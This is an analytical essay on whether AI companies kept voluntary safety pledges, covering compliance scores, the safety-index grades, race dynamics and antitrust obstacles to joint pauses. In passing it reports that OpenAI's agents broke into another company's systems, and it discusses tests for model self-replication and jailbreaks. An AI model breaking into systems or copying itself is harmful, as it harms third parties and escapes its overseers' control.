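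Two of the four researchers answered all 480 questions independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people who each award a point about half the time would agree on about half the questions by chance, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. All four discussed the other 117 questions until they settled on an answer.

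The 16 signatories scored 53.3% on average. The table shows the results for seven of them, with the overall average in the last column.

| Promise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Apple | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
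| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 14% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Helping with society's problems | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 35% |
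| All 30 questions | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 53.3% |

Small differences in the bottom row mean little. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one answer. Promises with more questions also count for more. If all eight promises counted equally, Microsoft would move ahead of Google and the overall average would fall to 49%, but Apple would still be last by a wide margin.

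Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger listed in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared unpublished information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Anthropic scored zero on helping with society's problems, which is odd given how broad that promise is. The researchers wanted evidence of programmes for the general public and didn't count Anthropic's courses on using Claude.

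### Why a zero may not mean a broken promise

Only the promise on public reporting requires a company to publish anything. A company that kept one of the other seven promises without telling anyone would score zero on that promise, just like a company that ignored it. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed description of how a company guards them could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did publish some of what they do, so companies can safely disclose something.

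Apple scored 13.3%, but it signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen months. Its technical report described red-teaming but not which dangers the testers looked for, so Apple earned no point for it. Apple also planned to label AI-generated images but had not yet shown that it was doing so. The study found very little evidence about Apple, so the low score doesn't show that it broke its promises. Still, five months was enough time for Apple to publish a page about what it was doing.

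Some companies earned points for promises that didn't apply to them. Eight of the 16 make no models that generate sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave them full credit for marking AI content. This partly explains the 92% average for that promise. The eight companies that do make such models averaged about 84%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points from automatic credit. Palantir got seven of its 14 that way, because the researchers also gave it full credit for protecting model weights on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models.

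Palantir probably also explains why the study reports two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The signatories earned 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%) if Palantir's three count, and 8 (16.7%) if they don't. The full version of the study doesn't explain the difference, and the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings also contains both figures. The lower figure is more useful because Palantir had no frontier model to protect.

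The study's scoring is stricter than the pledge on one promise. The commitments let a company either set up new rewards for people who report weaknesses or include AI systems in an existing reward programme, but the study counts these as two separate requirements. Google, Amazon and Meta took the second option, as the pledge allows, and got half marks. If either option were enough, the average for this promise would rise from 34% to 50%.

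Elsewhere the scoring is lenient, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

The researchers also rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers decided that publishing alone didn't count as sharing, but gave Meta the points because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who find bugs, but got no points for it because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

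The 53% is therefore a better measure of how well companies document their conduct than of the conduct itself. The two are related, because a company that has done the work can usually say so without revealing secrets. But I would not be surprised if the true figure were ten or twenty points higher or lower.

### Did the pledge improve companies, or did careful ones sign first?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

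These two patterns are nearly the same, because the seven July signatories are the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. This is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early, because most of Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft in early 2024, leaving few people to keep its promises or write about them.

One explanation is that the pledge and the Forum changed what companies did. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members comply, and companies that signed in July had slightly longer to act. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time mattered much, because even the later signatories had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. They hypothesize that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

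A third explanation is that the scores separate frontier developers from other companies, regardless of how careful they are about safety. The commitments describe what a developer of frontier models might do, and most companies in the July group were such developers. Salesforce, by contrast, sells business software and has less reason to test whether a model can copy itself.

Membership also earns a company points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the 30 questions, one about sharing information with other companies and one about belonging to a forum that discusses risks. Together, those questions are worth 6.7 percentage points, at most a fifth of the gap between members and non-members.

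The study has no scores from before the pledge, so it cannot show whether signing changed what the companies did. Its searches covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so practices older than the pledge could earn points. OpenAI, for example, earned both points for its bug report reward programme, which it launched in April 2023, three months before it signed.

The researchers have published their reasons and sources for all 480 answers, so somebody could date each practice and count only those that began after the company signed. That count would give an upper limit on the pledge's effect, because companies would have adopted some of those practices anyway. The researchers suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

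### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check because the frameworks are public and had a due date. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit.

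xAI's case is less clear. It published a draft in time for the summit, but the draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. The company said it would release a revised version within three months and took about six. Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether a draft that covered none of its current models counts as a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent information. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. The table combines its account of who has kept the Seoul promise with its July 2026 grades. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai.

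| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework in June 2026 | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | D | F |
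| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F | F |

Meta reports that most of its framework is in operation. OpenAI is still working on its framework, but the reviewers gave it a better grade than Meta's. A company can put an undemanding framework into practice faster than a demanding one, so the share it has completed means little unless one also knows what it set out to do. The Institute took Anthropic's status from the company's own survey answer, and Meta's entry has the same wording as Anthropic's.

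Publishing a safety framework may not be enough to keep the promise. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed risk threshold to a decision about release. If that is right, xAI's framework lacks the plan for crossed thresholds that the company promised in Seoul.

Z.ai and Mistral signed the pledge but did not publish a framework. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Signing that statement required nothing of Z.ai, whereas outsiders could have held the company to a published framework.

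Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copies. The complaint is fair for some of the index's questions, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a framework. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for downloadable models, and Meta wrote a framework while it was giving away Llama's weights.

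The index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Judging by METR's list of published frameworks, most of the Seoul signatories that have not published a framework are smaller or based outside the United States.

### What the index measures

Seven academics and policy experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The Institute gave the reviewers public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

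The result is an expert opinion about safety, which only partly overlaps with promise-keeping. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence, a campaign that the Institute organised and that none of the shared pledges requires companies to support. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed on a C or split between a B and a D.

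The index and the study of the 2023 commitments rank companies in much the same order. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the top four in the index, and they finished in nearly that order in the study eighteen months earlier. The marks look very different because they measure different things. OpenAI got 83% in the study, which checked whether companies had published minimal evidence of each step, and a C in the index, for which experts judged whether companies' precautions were good enough.

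The agreement between the earlier study and the Future of Life Institute's index is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect model weights, the promise with the lowest score in the earlier study, because they rarely disclose this.

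The grades have not improved much since the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. By the following July, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers also complained of "moving goalposts" because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

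Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. But weakening a framework doesn't by itself break the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to revise its framework if it explains the changes publicly.

### Accusations and replies

The signatories promised to test whether their models can copy themselves. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. The claim came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work.

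Meta replied that it didn't test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. That assessment has some value, because a model that can't break into computers may be unlikely to spread by itself, but it isn't the test Meta promised. Arguing that its models weren't powerful enough for the commitments to cover would perhaps have been a stronger defence, but Meta's reported reply didn't do so.

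Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's reward programme for bug reports excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them. They cited an OpenAI announcement from 2023, so a change to the programme after Stein-Perlman's complaint can't explain the difference. Stein-Perlman accepted that the pledge's wording was so vague that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes left out jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

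A third dispute was about how quickly OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed the internal tests through in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

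The 2023 commitments set no minimum time for testing, so OpenAI may have kept its promise even if the whistleblower was right. Although a week of hurried testing defeats much of the purpose of the commitments, it meets their wording.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published one about three weeks later. It said the report came later because the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

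Calling the model "experimental" is a weak defence, because the public could already use it and the 2023 commitments require a report on every significant public release within their scope. Google's better argument is that neither pledge sets a date for the report. But a report that arrives three weeks after release has lost some of its value, because people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it.

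Promises to share information rarely lead to disputes of this kind, because outsiders see little of what companies share. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had successfully exchanged information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute noted that the Forum didn't specify which companies had taken part or what kinds of incident they had discussed. OpenAI earned full marks for sharing information in the study of the 2023 commitments, but it told the Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

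## Which incentives pull against a safety pledge?

Keeping a safety pledge takes staff, computing power and time, and a competitor can use all three to improve its product. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models, for example, adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that uses these resources for safety while its rivals don't may fall behind, and it usually can't see what its rivals are doing.

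### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to test their next model carefully or cut corners. They earn 6 each if both are careful and 4 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it releases its model first and earns 9, while its careful rival earns 2.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | Both earn 6 | A earns 2, B earns 9 |
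| A cuts corners | A earns 9, B earns 2 | Both earn 4 |

Company A earns more by cutting corners whatever Company B does. If B is careful, A earns 9 instead of 6, and if B isn't, A earns 4 instead of 2. B reasons the same way, so both cut corners and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a pledge doesn't change this unless the companies lose something by breaking it.

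If cutting corners costs a company more than 3, through a fine or lost customers, for example, the company earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does. At a cost of 4, a company that cuts corners earns 5 instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and nothing instead of 2 if its rival cuts corners too. If the penalty is between 2 and 3, a company earns more by cutting corners only when its rival is careful. At 2.5, it earns 6.5 instead of 6 against a careful rival, but 1.5 instead of 2 against one that cuts corners. One company then ends up careful and the other careless, and the careless one earns more.

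Developers release new models repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's carelessness. Suppose each stays careful as long as the other does, and cuts corners for good once the other has. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 3 now (9 instead of 6) and loses 2 in every later period (4 instead of 6). If it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, those losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. They match or outweigh the gain only if *d* is at least 0.6.

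A company may put little weight on future rounds (a low *d*) because its managers are impatient or because it may no longer be competing by then. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will permanently overtake it before the next round, its *d* can't be above 0.5, and it will cut corners on safety now.

Slow detection makes a pledge harder to sustain. If a breach takes two periods to detect, the careless company earns 9 twice before its rival responds, and *d* must be at least the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. If detection takes four periods, the threshold is 0.88. Companies can see a rival's release date immediately, but not how many days its testers had, so they will be most tempted to break promises that outsiders can't observe.

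### When carelessness also harms the careless company

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg argued in September 2026 that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In terms of the game, he was claiming that the market already imposes a penalty of more than 3 for carelessness.

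That may be true of a model that deletes its users' files. It is less likely to be true when the harm falls on other people. OpenAI's sales, for example, apparently kept growing after its agents broke into another company's systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that even a developer may be overconfident about its own model's safety, and that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A developer may therefore give too little weight to the worst accidents.

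An accident at one developer can also hurt the others, as Anthropic warned its investors. Suppose that each careless company lowers both companies' payoffs by 1.5. If only one company cuts corners, it now earns 7.5 and its careful rival earns 0.5. If both cut corners, they earn 1 each. Each company still does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so in a single round both do so and end up even worse off than before.

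Over many rounds, though, the shared damage makes companies more likely to stay careful. A company that breaks the arrangement gains only 1.5 at first and then loses 5 in every later period, so it will stay careful if its *d* is at least 0.23, compared with 0.6 without the shared damage. Fear of a disaster that hurts everyone therefore does little to restrain a company thinking only about its next release, but it can do a lot to restrain one that expects to be in business for years.

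### What happens when more teams join the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

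Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, but each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.

When *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they don't cut it at all.

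Armstrong and his colleagues repeated the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| Whose capability the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every case compared. Unexpectedly, teams' knowledge of where they stand in the race also increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

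Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When both enmity and *µ* are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

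Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Some of the large AI companies own parts of one another, which should reduce enmity. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Amazon would therefore lose less than most if Anthropic won.

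The finding about knowledge is a problem for shared pledges, because the 2023 commitments ask companies to publish what their new AI systems can do. But the teams in that model learn only about their rivals' capabilities, not about their precautions. In the repeated game, each company stays careful because it can see that the other is careful. A pledge that made companies disclose their safeguards in detail and their progress only roughly would fit both models better than the reverse.

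The percentages are only illustrative. The model has a single race with a finishing line, whereas real developers keep overtaking one another, and it assumes that all the teams dislike each other equally. The leader's problem probably carries over best to the real industry, since each week spent testing is more likely to lose a developer the lead when a rival is close behind.

### When companies would rather be careful

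Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, were more hopeful. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from being first, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and the market had made unsafe products in older industries expensive enough to deter companies from selling them. The payoffs in the game can therefore change, and the paper identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate.

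| Condition | In the two-company game | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other will probably be careful | Openness about safety work |
| Shared upside | Both earn more than 6 if both are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A lone careful company earns more than 2 | The same customers |
| Low advantage | A lone corner-cutter earns less than 9 | Fines, liability, a longer lead over rivals |
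| Shared downside | Both earn less than 4 if both cut corners | Fines and liability |

In the original game, trust alone doesn't make companies careful, because a company earns more by cutting corners even if its rival is certain to be careful. Trust could matter if fines reduced a lone corner-cutter's earnings from 9 to 5. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q* would then expect to earn 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from being careful and 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from cutting corners, so being careful is better if *q* is above two-thirds.

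In this second game a pledge can work without any further penalty. Each company wants to be careful if the other is, so neither has a reason to lie about its plans, and a public promise may be enough to raise *q* above two-thirds. The main question is therefore whether the real industry is more like the first game or the second, and companies may disagree about the answer. Askell and colleagues warned that if one developer takes the risks less seriously than the others, the cautious ones will expect it to cut corners and will trust it less.

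They also admitted they had simplified a great deal. Companies can be more or less careful, they can neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a rival has kept an agreement. The race may also be less fierce than it looks, because companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. Once a few recruits have done so, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

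If safety practices attract job candidates, companies have more reason to be careful, but the only evidence that they do is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but suspected that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei conceded that setting a good example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows this strategy therefore has to keep competing for the lead.

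### How much money is at stake, and how long a lead lasts

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this spending is for training frontier models, but a company that has already paid for chips and buildings loses money whenever they stand idle.

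The lead that all this spending buys can be very short. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on 7 September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and passed both by the end of the month. If a developer had delayed a top-ranked model that September for three weeks of extra tests, the model could have lost first place before its release.

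According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic was able to make this decision, the most cautious any developer has announced, partly because it was so far ahead.

Developers that publish their models' weights are fairly close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored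 58.

These lags limit what an agreement among the leading American developers could achieve, even if they all kept it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused for a year and nobody else did, several competitors would probably catch up.

### Competition with China as an argument

Opponents of regulation often say that restraint would let China take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, compared a proposed AI regulator to the DMV, the American driving licence office notorious for its queues. He said the regulator would handicap the United States because China would "not adopt the same constraints". In the two-company game, this corresponds to facing a rival that is certain to cut corners, where the careful player earns 2.

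Amodei wants regulation but rejects a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began his campaign for a slowdown, he wanted democratic countries to coordinate among themselves and also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In the meantime, he would protect the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft and copying of models, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

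Amodei proposes that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. At worst, this would delay each generation by two or three months. A country seven months ahead could accept that delay once or twice and keep its lead, but it could not do so in every generation unless its competitor slowed down as well.

Chinese AI development might also slow down if American models improved more slowly, because developers that learn from those models or copy them would have less to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier forward themselves. He considers the China objection manageable and not especially strong.

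The argument about China concerns the overall speed of American AI development, and most of the promises in the shared pledges have little effect on that. A company that tests its model for help with biological weapons and publishes the results does not give China seven months to catch up. The argument is much stronger against the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, because a developer that kept it might have to stop development for a long time.

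### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety frameworks include a *rival clause*, a provision that lets the company relax its safeguards if competitors do not match them. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous system. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous system is available, strict safeguards on a second one protect fewer people.

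In the repeated game, each company promises to be careful for as long as the other is, and this keeps both careful because a careless company suffers from the other's response. One can defend the clause as the same strategy, but if OpenAI weakened its protection against biological misuse because xAI had done so, the public, rather than xAI, would bear most of the harm. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard, and the rest would only have to be slightly better. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions have been met.

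In 2018, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead.

The framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was strengthening its monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. This suggests that an embarrassing incident can make a company more cautious despite the competition, though a rewritten framework without the rival clause would be better evidence.

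Anthropic had a clause about rivals before OpenAI did. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise to pause depend on competitors too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for California's safety law. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers will give the authorities one text and use another "for real".

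Anthropic explained its reasons more fully that June, in an essay on AI that can build its own successors. It said that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front, and that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

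Tech Trenches, a critical blog by a software developer, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one competitor will always refuse. The criticism is fair if Anthropic will pause only when every developer near the frontier does. But in the original game, a company that is careful alone earns 2 and doesn't make its rival any more careful, so a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do might not achieve much either. It matters more how many rivals would have to join before Anthropic paused, and the company hasn't given a number.

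In November Anthropic made one small promise that didn't depend on its competitors. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is apparently willing to do alone about a fifth of what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is one of the few published hints of how much competition reduces a company's caution, although Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and says the period may get longer.

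Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 14 days was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and which counts as safety research, which doesn't. It also noted that Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That warning is probably sincere, since a company has no obvious reason to tell investors about a competitive weakness it doesn't have.

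OpenAI now makes a similar argument. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued that a developer that holds back on its own can fall behind, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At the end of November, they proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they take AI past agreed limits. They left open where the limits should be and how a company would pass the check. OpenAI also decided to publish figures on how fast its models are improving, as a common measure of progress. These figures could help outsiders check an agreement, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, close rivals take more risks when they have this kind of information.

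### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, which is the obvious solution if none of them wants to slow down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically (*per se*), without considering the reasons for them. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example, and a joint pause could look exactly like one.

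Felstead's analysis shows how hard it is to design a pause that is both credible and legally safe. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, they make no agreement and face little legal risk, but none has any assurance that the others will stop. A formal agreement gives that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. In between, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and order the pauses. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

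A safety defence might not succeed even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company would still face years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government approved of the agreement.

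The wording of an agreement may matter as much as its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The firm's lawyers expect courts to treat the two very differently. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He said they could have talked about writing safety protocols together and treated delayed releases as merely a consequence.

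### The exemption the companies asked for

In September 2026 Amodei called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) took this to include discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

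Several officials and lawyers think the companies don't need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The government said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and AI developers could share warnings about dangerous model behaviour in much the same way. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

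Most of these statements concern sharing information, but Amodei also asked about speed. Mondaq points out that the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further and argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. No court has yet applied that reasoning to an AI pause, so a cautious company lawyer would be unlikely to rely on it.

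The government could reduce the uncertainty without granting an exemption. In December 2024 it withdrew its general guidelines on how competitors may work together. AI Central reported that in February 2026 officials asked for views on a replacement, but that they had published nothing by July. In September the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

Critics suspect the exemption would mainly protect the leaders from competition. Sacks called it a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a smaller developer that signed the 2023 commitments. He objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a sum few new competitors could match. The suspicion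 is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a joint slowdown would protect the leaders' market share.

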